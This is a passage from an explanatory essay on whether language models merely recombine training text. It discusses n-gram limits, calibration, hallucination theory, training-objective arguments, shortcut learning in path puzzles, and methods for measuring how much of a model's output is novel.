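A trigram model looks only at the two preceding words, which are "out of" in both sentences, so it has to give both the same continuation probabilities. If the only options are "her mind" and "his mind", and the model gives "her mind" probability q, it will be wrong with probability 1 − q after "She" and q after "He", which averages to one half for any q. Kalai and colleagues prove that no trigram model can do better on this pair. A table that looked back far enough to include "She" or "He" would fix the problem, but the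 data it needs grows exponentially with the number of words it looks back.

Distant context makes English text much easier to predict. With 27 symbols (the letters and a space) and no knowledge of English, the uncertainty is 4.75 bits per symbol, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. In 1948 Shannon estimated that structure within about eight letters removes roughly half of this uncertainty. His later *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* estimates that structure over up to 100 letters reduces it to around one bit per letter. He could not have obtained this figure from a table of 100-letter sequences, and he based it partly on people's guesses of the next letter.

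Most long contexts never occurred in the training text, so the next-token probabilities that a model gives for them can't be proportions counted from that text.

Some people defend the frequency sense by pointing out that a language model is a Markov chain if its whole context counts as the state. *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024) proves this for any model with a fixed vocabulary and a maximum context length. Each step of the chain adds a token to the context and, once the context is full, drops the oldest one. The probability of each step is the one the model gives to the added token.

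Zekri and colleagues illustrate this with a small GPT-like model that has two tokens, 0 and 1, and a maximum context of three tokens, which allows 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 possible contexts. They trained the model on a sequence of 40 digits, ran it on all 14 contexts and recorded the probabilities in a table. An n-gram model calculates its predictions from counts, but the researchers got this table by running the network, so they couldn't learn from the table alone how the network had produced the probabilities.

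Nobody could store such a table for a full-sized model, let alone fill it with counts. OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and a maximum context of 1,024 tokens, which allows about 10^4,814 full-length contexts. For GPT-3, Zekri and colleagues compare roughly 10^9,632 possible moves with 5 × 10^11 training tokens, each of which is an example of just one move.

The proof doesn't depend on the network's architecture, so it doesn't show how the model arrives at its probabilities. It does show a limit on memory, because text that has dropped out of the context can affect the next token only through the text that remains. When Zekri and colleagues ran their miniature model on its own output at a temperature of 1, after about 300 steps the starting text no longer affected how often each state came up. At a temperature of 2, this took about 30 steps.

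Someone who uses "probabilistic" in the frequency sense can still argue that the network approximates counts of much shorter sequences and blends them. This is a reasonable hypothesis, and researchers have tested it by measuring how often a model's predictions match n-gram counts. The Markov chain proof is irrelevant to their results.

### Confidence and calibration

A model's probabilities are forecasts of text. People often read them as confidence, so that 0.9 means the answer is very likely to be correct, but the two can differ. In George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, the torturer O'Brien tries to make his prisoner accept that two and two make five. A good predictor partway through a passage about this scene should sometimes give "five" a high probability, although the sum is wrong. The two can also differ because the same answer can be worded in several ways. If a model gives "Paris"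 a probability of 0.5 as the first word of its answer, and "The" and "It" share the rest, it may still name Paris every time.

Multiple-choice questions avoid the second difficulty because the answer is a single letter, so they allow a direct test of whether a model is calibrated. Kalai and colleagues explain calibration with the example of a weather forecaster. The forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70 per cent of the days for which they forecast a 70 per cent chance of rain, and the same holds for every other percentage.

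Pre-training tends to produce calibration even though nobody asks for it. Suppose that a model gives a certain group of answers a total probability of 0.9, but in the text those answers turn up only 60 per cent of the time. Now multiply their probabilities by a factor s and rescale everything so that the total is 1 again. The average loss changes by

ln(0.9s + 0.1) − 0.6 ln s

At s = 1, where nothing has changed yet, the slope of this expression is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3, which is exactly the size of the miscalibration. Because the slope isn't zero, a small adjustment will lower the loss. The loss is lowest at s = 1/6, where the group's total probability is 0.6 and the loss is 0.311 nats lower than at s = 1. Kalai and colleagues prove the general result for a group of all answers whose probability is above a certain threshold. If a model is flexible enough to make this adjustment, and its training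 has reached a point where no small change lowers the loss, it must be calibrated at that threshold. This doesn't guarantee that it is calibrated at every percentage, which has to be measured.

OpenAI measured this on GPT-4 in 2023, and Kalai and colleagues reprint the result. The base model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions with four options. After reinforcement learning, which uses a different measure of success, it was less well calibrated. The result covers one old model and one kind of question, so it may not hold for all base models, and it is even weaker evidence about current chatbots.

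A model can also be calibrated without having learned anything about the subject. If it gives each of the four options a probability of 0.25 on every question, it is perfectly calibrated. The bigram model is calibrated on its own training text because "am" followed "I" in two thirds of cases and the model gives it that probability. A calibrated model could therefore be a table of counts, so calibration is no evidence against the recombination claim. Calibration can, however, help show whether right answers are luck. If a model assigns 0.9 to some answers and 0.3 to others, and about 90 per cent of the first group and 30 per cent of the second are right, then its probabilities carry information about which answers are correct.

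### Bender on chance

In their 2021 paper, Bender, Gebru and colleagues described a model as combining linguistic forms "according to probabilistic information about how they combine", which is close to the frequency sense of "probabilistic". When Bender showed the sentence on a slide in a lecture at Harvey Mudd College in November 2024, she kept the word "haphazardly" but left out that clause, which is the part researchers could have checked against counts.

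In the same lecture, Bender said that when a model's output is correct, it is "just by chance". The Student Life's *Emily Bender on AI as a ‘stochastic parrot’*, an article in a student newspaper, reports that she added that people might as well ask a Magic 8 Ball, a toy that shows one of twenty stock answers when someone turns it over. The answer has no connection with the question, so how often the toy is right depends only on how well its stock answers happen to suit the questions.

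If this comparison held, a model would be right no more often than the best guess that ignores the question. For sums of two numbers below 1,000, that guess is 999, which is right once in a thousand times. The original GPT-3 got about 80 per cent of three-digit additions right, far too many for luck to explain, so its answers depended on the question. The calibration result for GPT-4 also supports this, though less directly.

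The comparison fits other questions much better. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model that has had post-training, for the first author's birthday, and told it to answer only "if you know". In three attempts it gave three different wrong dates. A correct one would have been luck. Nobody can work out an obscure person's birthday from other text, so a model or a person that has never seen the date can only guess.

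Kalai and colleagues estimate how common such guesses will be from the number of facts that occur exactly once in the training text. Their reasoning goes back to Turing. If many of the species in a sample have turned up just once, many others probably haven't turned up at all. In the same way, if 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, we should expect a base model to get at least 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. The theorem assumes that the facts follow no pattern, that the training text contains no errors and that the model is calibrated. Kalai and colleagues contrast these rare birthdays with Einstein's, which appears in many places and which large models seldom get wrong.

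*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023), an earlier paper by two of the same researchers, separates these cases from arithmetic. It finds no statistical reason why pre-training should lead to invented answers on systematic facts, such as the results of calculations, or on facts that tend to appear more than once in the training data. A model may still get these wrong for other reasons, such as a design that makes the task difficult. But whether a right answer is luck depends on the question, so we can't tell just from knowing that the model predicts the next token.

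Bender may be making the weaker claim that a model's training doesn't aim at truth, so any true output is a side effect. The loss does lack a term for truth. If most of the training text repeats a misconception, a base model will learn to repeat it. If a country changes its capital after the training text was collected, the model will keep naming the old one unless someone adds the news to its context. But a side effect can be reliable, as when we tell a tree's age by counting its rings, which don't form in order to record it. A model's answers depend on what people have written, so they tend to be true where that writing is accurate and gives the model enough information.

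Bender's case against chatbots as search engines doesn't depend on the claim about chance. On one slide, she says that a system that is right 95 per cent of the time is arguably more dangerous than one that is right 50 per cent of the time, presumably because people stop checking it. A system that answered by chance, like a Magic 8 Ball, couldn't score 95 per cent on open questions, so this objection is about reliable systems. On another slide, she says that even a system that was always right would be a bad way to find information, since people would no longer compare sources or refine their questions. The announcement of the lecture in Harvey Mudd College's *2024 Dr. Bruce J. Nelson ’74 Distinguished Speaker Series* (2024) makes the same argument. One can accept both objections and still think that a model's correct answers usually have a better explanation than luck.

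### What a testable version has to assert

The argument seems strong because "probabilistic" changes meaning between the premise and the conclusion. The premise is true in the output sense and the whole-context sense, so anyone who denies it looks uninformed. But in those senses it is also true of systems that recombine nothing. The conclusion needs either the frequency sense, which someone has to demonstrate for a particular model, or the chance sense, which is false for many kinds of question. When a newspaper says that a chatbot repeats whatever is most probable, readers can't tell which sense it means. The most probable continuation of a whole conversation may be a sentence that nobody has written before, which therefore can't be the most frequent continuation in the training text.

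To have content, the claim has to specify a model, a training text, the length of the pieces and the rule that joins them. For example, someone could claim that a certain base model's next-word probabilities depend only on the last five words of the context and on what followed those words, or the last few of them, in the training text. This allows for smoothing and for any blend of longer and shorter counts. Researchers can test the claim without seeing the training text, because it implies that two contexts ending in the same five words must get the same next-word probabilities. The sentences about losing one's mind both end in "and was completely out of". If the model reliably prefers "her" after one and "his" after the other, the claim is false.

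The critic can respond by making the pieces longer. A piece of 50 words instead of five always includes the cue, but hardly any sequence of 50 words occurs in the training text more than once, and most of the contexts that users write don't occur there at all. The counts then predict that the model copies the training text when the context occurs there, and they give no prediction otherwise. Correct answers to new questions would refute this version too, if the model gives them much more often than the best guess that ignores the question would be correct. Searching the training text for each question and its answer would show whether they are new.

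The critic could also respond that the model groups similar words and contexts together, as Pereira's did with its 16 classes. This makes the claim much more plausible, but it also turns it into the claim about surface patterns, so the critic has to say which patterns count as surface ones. If the rule for adding two numbers counts as a pattern among digits, a model could do everything a calculator does and the claim would still hold.

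Results may also fall between the extremes. A model might answer new questions far better than chance but do worse when the correct answer consists of uncommon words. Frequency would then influence its output but not fully determine it. The claim that the model *only* recombines words would be false, and the useful question would be how much of its output the counts can explain. The claim could still be true if the model did no better on new questions than the best blind guess whenever the counts didn't help.

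## Checking whether the training objective decides what the model becomes

Developers train a language model to predict the next token. Concluding that the model is therefore only a next-token predictor requires assuming that the training objective fixes how the trained model works. The loss doesn't fix this, because at each position it depends only on the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Two networks that output the same probabilities therefore have the same loss, even if they compute them in completely different ways. The objective may still make some of these ways more likely than others, so it matters which ones it favours and how strongly.

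Millière and Buckner define the redescription fallacy as inferring that a system can't have some mental capacity because someone can describe its operations in simpler, less flattering terms. By the same reasoning, a piano couldn't produce harmony, since it is a set of hammers hitting strings, and a brain couldn't think, since it is a set of neurons firing. They add that such an argument is valid if it comes with evidence that a system of the kind described can't do what is claimed. Such evidence exists for trigram models. Kalai and colleagues proved that no trigram model can reliably choose between "her mind" and "his mind" when the pronoun that determines the right choice is too far back. Being a trigram model is therefore a good reason to conclude that a system can't do this, but being a next-token predictor is not, because a next-token predictor that looks further back can get both sentences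 right.

Pointing out the fallacy doesn't show that a language model does anything clever. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine, now known as Blockhead, that converses as well as an adult by looking up replies that a large team wrote in advance for everything a judge might say. Most philosophers agree that such a machine wouldn't be intelligent. Blockhead could also output a next-token distribution and have a low loss. Millière and Buckner think that language models are more than Blockheads, but they suggest assuming at first that a model is one and looking for evidence against it. This assumption isn't far-fetched, because neural networks can memorise randomly assigned labels for millions of examples, even though there is no rule to learn.

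### A table and an adder

The example with numbers up to 99 showed that the training loss does not distinguish a program that stores sums in a table from one that adds. A larger example helps show which of the two training favours. There are 810,000 sums of two three-digit numbers, from 100 + 100 to 999 + 999. Suppose a training text contains 81,000 of them, picked at random, each with its answer as one token.

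There are 1,799 possible answers, from 200 to 1,998. If the program with the table guesses evenly among them whenever it has no entry for a sum, its loss on that sum is ln 1,799, or 7.495 nats. When the new sums come at random from all 810,000, the table has an entry for one in ten, so the program's average loss is 0.9 × 7.495, or about 6.7 nats, while the adder's is still about 0.

Better guessing hardly lowers the table's loss. There are 900 different sums that give 1,099 and only one that gives 200, and a program that guesses totals in these proportions has an average loss of 6.6 nats. Another program guesses evenly but also looks up each sum the other way round, so that an entry for 345 + 678 serves for 678 + 345. It has an answer for about 19 per cent of sums, and its average loss is 6.1 nats. Doing part of the arithmetic helps much more, as you can see from the losses on sums without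 an entry.

| What the program works out | Average loss in nats |
|---|---|
| Nothing, so it guesses evenly | 7.5 |
| How common each total is | 7.3 |
| The sum of the hundreds digits | 5.1 |
| The sum of the hundreds and tens digits | 2.8 |
| The whole sum | 0 |

Gradient descent changes the weights in small steps. Each piece of the method for addition lowers the loss, so a network can learn the method gradually.

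When a training run goes through most of its text only once, nearly every batch is new. Storing the answer to one sum lowers the loss later only if the same sum comes up again, whereas learning to add lowers it on every sum. Training on plenty of fresh text therefore favours learning to add over memorising answers.

The training objective doesn't guarantee that the network will learn a rule for addition, however. The network may have too few layers to carry out the rule, or gradient descent may settle on something that works only for some sums. If the training text contained no sums beginning with 999, a program that added correctly except in those cases would also have a training loss of zero. Repeating the text makes a table of stored answers more competitive with a rule, because the same sums keep coming back. Some facts, such as the birthdays of obscure people, follow no pattern, so no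 program can do better than a table. The same objective can therefore favour a rule for one part of the text and stored answers for another.

### Evolution and the brain

The blogger Scott Alexander makes the general case against "only a next-token predictor" in Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (2026). He is responding to a debate about Kelsey Piper's article in The Argument, which pointed out that chatbots also undergo other kinds of training. Some readers objected that this later training only adds to a machine that still runs on next-token prediction. Alexander's argument doesn't depend on the later training, so it applies to base models too.

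Alexander describes people as the product of several processes, one inside another. Evolution favoured genes that led to survival and reproduction. The genome is too small to contain everything a person needs to know, so evolution produced brains that learn, and learning then produced particular skills. Someone solving a maths problem isn't working out how to have children, even though evolution selected their ancestors for having them. A monk can choose celibacy using a brain that was shaped by selection for reproduction. Alexander argues that, in the same way, training selects for next-token prediction, but a model needn't contain anything that looks like a calculation of which tokens tend to go together.

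Evolution selected for reproduction, yet it produced people who can do arithmetic. This refutes the principle that a thing can do only what the process that made it selected for, but it doesn't show what language models are like. Evolution also produced the reflex that pulls a hand away from a hot stove, which requires no reasoning. Knowing only that evolution selects for reproduction, we couldn't predict whether a given behaviour comes from a reflex or from reasoning. We likewise can't tell from next-token training alone whether a model's answer comes from a stored table or from a method for working it out.

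A critic can also object that a person doing sums isn't reproducing at that moment, while a language model is predicting the next token every time it runs. This is true, but it describes the form of the output, and the adder also predicts the next token every time it runs.

Alexander admits that the evolution analogy is slightly off, because reproduction corresponds better to an AI company's aim of making a profit. He compares next-token prediction more closely to predictive coding, the theory that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and adjusts its connections when its predictions are wrong. On this theory, a child learns to add partly because only addition predicts what a teacher will say after "three plus three is". Alexander calls this an oversimplification and says the two kinds of prediction match very closely but not exactly.

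He also says that neuroscientists increasingly see predictive coding as a key organising principle of the brain. But the theory is still disputed, and it is much more general than an account of how children learn arithmetic. The parallel holds only if the theory is right, and even then it shows that learning by prediction can lead to thought in a system that also has a body, senses and a structure shaped by evolution. A language model has a different structure and predicts something different, and Alexander himself expects such differences to affect what each system is good at. Both analogies therefore show that a process with a narrow target can produce thinking, but not that next-token training has done so. For that, he cites a different kind of evidence, one study in which researchers looked inside Claude to see how it decides where to break a line.

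### What a model is for

Another argument against "only" starts from what a thing is for. In *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024) ask why anyone who wants the simplest description of a model should stop at tokens, when they could go further and say that it only multiplies and adds numbers. (This Downes is a philosopher at the University of Utah, not the Stephen Downes who wrote *You Are Not a Parrot*.) Grzankowski and colleagues think that description goes too far, because developers have adjusted the arithmetic to predict words. They then apply the same reasoning to the claim that a model only predicts words.

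Their example is Play-Doh, which began as a wallpaper cleaner. It really became a toy, because after children started playing with it, the manufacturer sold it as a toy and improved it as one, for instance by adding colours and making moulds. WD-40 is a liquid designed to displace water from machine parts. Many people use it as a lubricant, but there isn't much evidence that its maker has changed the formula to suit them, so Grzankowski and colleagues say it is still just a water displacer. They think language models are like Play-Doh, since developers train the models further to answer questions, give advice and make jokes.

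This argument depends on post-training. By the same test, a base model that people use to answer questions is like WD-40, because nobody has adjusted it for that purpose. The argument is also about a model's function, not how the model works. A chemist can't work out what Play-Doh is made of from the fact that it is now a toy. A chatbot's function could be to give advice even if it produced all of that advice by stitching together sentences from advice columns.

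Grzankowski and colleagues' second argument doesn't depend on post-training. A model trained on baseball and a model trained on baking would both predict the next token, but only the first would be good at saying who pitched no-hitters in the 1970s. Next-token prediction doesn't explain that difference. They compare people who explain models this way with biologists who tried to explain all of evolution by the selection of single genes. Genes have to work together in a genome, and some spread by copying themselves even though they disrupt the rest of it. Biologists who look only at genes miss this conflict. Similarly, they argue, a model assembles its text token by token, but it also learns a network of relations among tokens, and that network accounts for whole sentences and paragraphs.

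They are right that "next-token predictor" leaves a lot unexplained. But the example would work just as well with two n-gram models. One that counted word sequences in books about baseball would also do better on baseball than on eggs, and would also contain a large network of relations among tokens. So this argument gives a reason to look for a fuller explanation of a model's behaviour, but that explanation could still be recombination.

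The word "only" is also a problem here. Grzankowski and colleagues quote Murray Shanahan as an example of the view they oppose. Shanahan calls it "an engineering fact" that a language model does next-token prediction, but in the same passage he says that this is enough to solve reasoning problems the model hasn't seen before. He accepts the description but reaches almost the opposite conclusion to that of people who use it to dismiss language models.

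### The detective novel

Some defenders of language models draw the opposite conclusion from the training objective, arguing that a model that predicts text well enough must understand what the text is about. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has given the example of a detective novel that stops just before the detective names the murderer. To predict the name, a reader has to follow the plot, the characters and the clues.

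The example shows that the next token can depend on almost anything, so predicting it is not a trivial task by nature. But the conclusion about actual models follows only if they predict such tokens as well as someone who has solved the mystery. The loss is an average over all tokens, so it can be low even if the model hasn't solved anything. Suppose that a novel has 100,000 tokens and six suspects. A model that assigns the suspects equal probability has a loss of ln 6, or 1.79 nats, on the murderer's name. Solving the case would eliminate that loss, but it would lower the average for the whole novel by only about 0.00002 nats per token.

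Sutskever's defenders can reply that following a plot also helps a model predict many other tokens, such as those that depend on who could be in the room or what each person knows. That makes it more likely that training will teach a model to follow plots, but we would still need to test how well a given model does so. A model could also name the murderer without working anything out, if it had been trained on a review of the book or had learned that the murderer is usually someone the reader didn't suspect.

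*Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (Cao and Vempala, 2025) gives a more exact counterexample, a text that begins "The prime factors of 49990139543 are". Such text is easy to produce in large amounts by choosing the primes first, multiplying them, and writing the product at the beginning. To continue it correctly, a model has to factor the product. Mathematicians know no efficient way to do this for very large numbers and generally assume that none exists. If they are right, any language model that runs in reasonable time will fail once the numbers are large enough. Perfect prediction of this text therefore requires the ability to factor huge numbers, but training on it wouldn't give a model that ability. Similarly, even if perfect prediction requires understanding, concluding that a model understands requires evidence about how well it predicts.

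For any body of text, some possible next-token predictor matches the text's probabilities exactly. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, call this the most tempting defence of next-token prediction. They answer that this shows such a predictor exists, but not that training will find it.

Even perfect predictions wouldn't determine what happens inside a model. *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models* (Hong, 2026) gives a short mathematical argument for this. If we add randomly drifting numbers to a perfect predictor's internal state, and its final step ignores them, its predictions stay perfect but its internal state is different. This case is artificial, but it shows why we can't tell from a correct name at the end of a novel how the model found it.

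### What a very low loss would guarantee

Cao and Vempala prove a weaker, precise version of Sutskever's idea, one about a model's output rather than its understanding. They show that, under certain conditions, training on one token at a time also makes longer stretches of the output resemble real text.

A checker is a program that reads some context and the next *k* tokens and gives a yes-or-no verdict, such as whether the tokens contain an arithmetic mistake. If it flags 5 per cent of real continuations and 30 per cent of a model's, its advantage is the difference, 0.25. If every checker up to a certain size has an advantage close to zero, none of them can reliably tell the model's continuations from real ones. A trigram model would fail this test, because a checker that looks at four or more words at a time would easily detect that the model's text isn't grammatical.

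The proof uses the fact that any checker with an advantage also provides a way to lower the loss. Take the model's probability for each possible continuation of *k* tokens, and multiply it by *e*^(−0.25), or 0.78, if the checker would flag that continuation. Then rescale all the probabilities so that they add up to 1. The model now writes continuations that the checker flags 25 per cent of the time instead of 30, which is closer to real text. If *k* is 20 and every stretch of text behaves like this, the average loss falls by about 0.003 nats per token. For any checker with advantage *a*, Cao and Vempala prove that a correction of this kind lowers the loss by at least

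a² / 4k

which is about 0.0008 nats in this case.

A slightly larger network can carry out the correction itself. So if some checker has a large advantage against the best network of one size, the best network of the next size must have a noticeably lower loss. If the next size up hardly lowers the loss, no checker has a large advantage. The loss can't fall below zero, so it can drop noticeably at only a limited number of sizes. Cao and Vempala pick a starting size at random from a range containing ten times that many sizes. They then have at least a 90 per cent chance of needing to train only two networks, and they never have to find or build a checker.

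The theorem has demanding assumptions:

- It covers recurrent networks, which read one token at a time and keep a running internal state. Most current language models are transformers.
- It assumes that training finds the lowest loss possible for a network of a given size, which gradient descent doesn't guarantee.
- It uses the true probabilities of all texts of a certain kind, whereas real training has only a sample, and Cao and Vempala leave open how large the sample would have to be.
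- It limits the size and running time of the checkers and lets them see only *k* new tokens. An advantage is also an average, so a rare mistake can escape notice.
- It keeps the network fairly small but allows its running time to grow exponentially with *k*.

The last of these explains how the theorem can be true even though factoring is hard. A small checker can verify proposed factors by multiplying them, so the theorem implies that there is a network of modest size that finds the right ones. But that network might take far too long to run.

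Under these assumptions, a model with a low enough next-token loss also produces long passages that follow any rule a small program could check, apart from occasional errors. This matters because many people assume that training on one token at a time can teach a model only which token tends to follow which. The result does not show how the network produces such passages, and nobody has shown that a real training run meets the conditions.

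### How the loss at one token shapes the work done at another

At every position, a network computes a set of numbers, its activations, to predict the next token. The activations of trained transformers also contain information that this prediction doesn't need, even though the models are trained only to predict the next token. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) traces where that information comes from.

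Suppose a story contains the sentence "Anna put the key in the drawer." The token after "drawer" is a full stop, and knowing where the key is doesn't help predict it. Rofin and colleagues describe three ways training can still affect what the network computes at "drawer". One is direct learning, in which the loss on the full stop changes the weights so that the activations at "drawer" predict the full stop better.

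Pre-caching works through attention, the mechanism that lets each position in a transformer use the activations of earlier positions. If Anna goes to fetch the key from the drawer two pages later, the model can use its activations at the first "drawer" to predict the second. The loss on the later word therefore also changes the weights that produced the earlier activations, making those activations more useful for later predictions.

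In circuit sharing, the network learns the computation elsewhere. In another story, tracking where an object is may help predict the very next token, so the network learns to do it there. Because it uses the same weights at every position, it also does this at "drawer", where the result isn't needed yet. Rofin and colleagues prove that, for any position and layer, the gradient that training uses to adjust the weights splits exactly into these three parts.

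They tested the idea by training small two-layer transformers with some of these routes blocked. To block pre-caching, they let later positions read earlier activations as usual, but stopped the losses at those later positions from changing how the network computed the earlier activations. To block circuit sharing, they used one set of weights for the first part of each sequence and another set for the rest.

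Each sequence had 20 tokens from a vocabulary of three, here called A, B and C. The first ten were random. In the Majority task, the other ten repeated whichever token had been most frequent. In Conditioned Majority, they repeated whichever token had most often come straight after an A. (In a tie, they were a random mix of the tied tokens.) For example, a sequence might begin C A B C C A B C A C. There are five Cs, so in Majority the rest is all C. But A is followed by B twice and by C once, so in Conditioned Majority the rest is all B.

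For Majority, the model only has to count tokens when it reaches the second half. Conditioned Majority takes two steps. The first layer has to record at every position whether the preceding token was an A. The second layer can then find the positions that follow an A and count the tokens there. During the first half, the record doesn't help predict the next token, which is random. The researchers trained ten models of each kind and measured how often they predicted the first token of the second half correctly.

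| Task | Nothing blocked | Circuit sharing blocked | Pre-caching blocked | Both blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Conditioned Majority | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.76 |

Without pre-caching, nothing in the first half rewards the model for recording what came before each token, and it never learns to solve Conditioned Majority properly. The model can still learn the task when circuit sharing is blocked, because the losses in the second half can still reach the first set of weights through attention. Circuit sharing still affects the activations, though. The researchers trained probes, small models that predict a given fact from the activations, to find the relevant information in the first half. The probes did worst when both routes were blocked and better when either one was unblocked.

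Even on a task as small as Conditioned Majority, the training objective and a model's accuracy weren't enough to identify the method it had learned. The ordinary models got 99 per cent of answers right, but the influence of the three routes showed no clear pattern. Rofin and colleagues think these models probably found a less robust shortcut instead of the expected method. The models with separate weights for the two halves did rely on pre-caching.

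The researchers then trained four-layer models on simple children's stories. The loss was 2.53 nats with pre-caching and 3.29 without it, so the models blocked from pre-caching typically gave the actual next token less than half as much probability. Probes could read parts of speech and grammatical relations from the blocked models about as well as from the others. Pre-caching mattered more for a less local fact, a token's position in the story. Rofin and colleagues also found signs of pre-caching and circuit sharing in a model trained on the board game Othello.

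Pre-caching is easy to mistake for planning. The researchers searched the activations of the 2-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2 for features that mainly affected later predictions. These features were less useful than others for guessing which tokens would come a few places ahead. The researchers conclude that such guesses probably succeed because neighbouring tokens call for similar information, rather than because the model plans its words in advance.

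These experiments refute the idea that next-token training can teach a network only what helps it predict the next token. They are weaker evidence against the claim that models use only surface patterns, because whether the preceding token was an A is a fact about symbols. A critic could accept all of Rofin and colleagues' findings and still say that the stored information is about words rather than drawers and keys.

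### When training finds a shortcut

Later tokens can shape what a model computes earlier, but this doesn't always happen when a task requires it. Bachmann and Nagarajan designed a puzzle in which it fails. Several paths lead out from one starting point without ever meeting again. The model gets a shuffled list of the links, the start and a goal at the end of one path, and has to write out the route. For example:

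- links: 85→22, 12→40, 7→63, 31→85, 40→7, 12→31
- start: 12
- goal: 22
- route: 12, 31, 85, 22

The only real decision comes right after the start, where the route could continue with 31 or 40. The easy way to choose correctly is to work backwards from the goal. The goal, 22, comes from 85, which comes from 31, which comes from 12.

During training, however, the context contains the correct earlier part of the route when the model predicts each number. Once 31 is in the context, the model can find the link that begins with 31 and copy the other end, then do the same with 85. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping its hoof but was responding to cues from its trainer. The model soon predicts these later numbers perfectly, so it learns nothing more from them. It can then learn to work backwards only from the first decision.

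Partial progress on that decision doesn't lower the loss. When a model learns to add numbers, getting the hundreds digits right already lowers the loss by a lot. Here, a model that traces the route back from 22 to 85 but no further still has to guess between 31 and 40. In Bachmann and Nagarajan's analysis, a model learning from such a signal may have to search through a number of combinations of steps that grows exponentially with the length of the path.

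The experiments supported this. The researchers trained models on 200,000 of these puzzles, using numbers from 0 to 99, until they got every training puzzle right. On new puzzles of the same shape, the models were right about 50 per cent of the time with two paths and 20 per cent with five, about as often as if they had picked a path at random. They must therefore have memorised the first step of each training puzzle, much as the table stores its sums. When the researchers supplied a randomly chosen first step, the models almost always followed that path to its end, even if it led away from the goal, as we would expect from a model that had learned the cheat.

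The failure occurred in a small transformer trained from scratch, in the large version of GPT-2, which had already had ordinary pre-training, and in Mamba, which has a different architecture. All of these could solve the puzzle when the researchers changed the training text so that each route ran backwards from the goal, which makes every step follow from the one before it. The models were still trained with the ordinary next-token loss on the same kind of puzzle, but they now learned a method that worked on new puzzles. Knowing that a network was trained to predict the next token therefore isn't enough to tell whether it will learn such a method.

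Bachmann and Nagarajan also tried keeping the original order and hiding the correct earlier steps during training, so that the model had to predict the whole route from the list of links. On most puzzles, this was so hard that the models couldn't fit even the training examples. The method worked on some of the easier puzzles, where the models learned the end of the route before the beginning, as they would if they were working backwards.

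This problem differs from a more familiar objection to next-token prediction, made by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, that small errors add up as a model generates text. That objection assumes that the model has learned good probabilities and sometimes fails to follow them, so another program could check its work and go back to fix mistakes. In the path puzzle, the model never learned the right probabilities for the first step, so such a program could not recover them.

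The puzzle is artificial, and the models were small by current standards, so the result doesn't show that large models fail at planning in general. Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect that something similar happens with fiction. An author may decide on a character's past and then invent a conflict for it to resolve, but the reader meets the conflict first. A model could learn to write a resolution that fits everything before it without learning to set one up. They haven't tested this and say it would be hard to test. Training text that gives the reasoning before the answer should avoid the problem, as the backwards routes did, but novels rarely include the author's planning.

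## Measuring how much of the output is copied or recombined

To find out how much of a model's output comes from its training text, researchers cut the output into fragments and search the training text for each one. The result depends heavily on how long the fragments are. Suppose that a training text consists of two sentences:

- The old dog slept by the fire all through the winter.
- A cat sat by the door and waited for the rain to stop.

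A model trained on them writes "The old cat slept by the door and waited for the winter to stop." This table covers every run of neighbouring words in the new sentence, including overlapping runs.

| Length of fragment | Fragments in the new sentence | Fragments not in the training text | Share that is new |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 word | 14 | 0 | 0% |
| 2 words | 13 | 3 | 23% |
| 5 words | 10 | 7 | 70% |
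| 10 words | 5 | 5 | 100% |

The new pairs are "old cat", "cat slept" and "winter to". The share of new fragments never falls as fragments get longer, because if a long fragment occurs in the training text, so do all its parts.

Real training texts contain most of the short fragments people are likely to write. Liu, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Infini-gram*, compared new human text with a corpus of 360 billion tokens. For each token in the new text, they found the longest run of tokens just before it that also occurred in the corpus. This run was at least four tokens long in over 90 per cent of cases, and its median length was six. So even if nearly all of a model's four-token fragments occur in its training text, the same is true of fragments written by people who have never read that text.

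### Searching a training text

Reading through trillions of tokens for every fragment would take far too long, so researchers first build an index. Liu and colleagues use a suffix array, which lists every position in a text in the alphabetical order of the text that starts there. For the string "aabaca", the sorted texts are "a", "aabaca", "abaca", "aca", "baca" and "ca", so the list is 6, 1, 2, 4, 3, 5. This order groups all occurrences of a fragment in one block. The letter "a" begins the first four entries, so it occurs four times. A program finds the two ends of a block by repeatedly halving the list, which takes about 40 steps for a trillion tokens. Liu and colleagues built an index of 1.4 trillion tokens in about two days on one machine, and counting a fragment in it takes less than 20 milliseconds on average.

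Researchers then run the same search on human writing that the model didn't train on. If 30 per cent of a model's fragments are new, that figure is hard to interpret without the equivalent figure for people writing the same kind of text. The human text must not be in the index, or all of it will look copied. Liu and colleagues therefore removed documents that overlapped heavily with their test text.

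McCoy and colleagues (2021) used this kind of search in RAVEN, which measures the share of fragments in a model's output that don't occur in its training text. Merrill and colleagues (2024) made such searches faster with Rusty-DAWG and also examined the probability a model assigns to fragments that do occur. Both studies look for exact matches, so a close paraphrase of a training document counts as new.

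Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generation Novelty Through the Lens of Semantic Similarity*, searched the training text by meaning instead. They used SmolLM and SmolLM2, small models of 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters whose entire training text is public. One network turned each chunk of the training text into a list of numbers, so that chunks with similar content had similar lists. For each output, they retrieved the 100 closest chunks. A second network compared pieces of the output, 50 to 500 tokens long, with those chunks, and they kept the best match for each piece. They then divided the model's scores by the median score of new human text. A result of 1 means that the output is as close to the training text as new human writing is, and a higher result means that it is closer.

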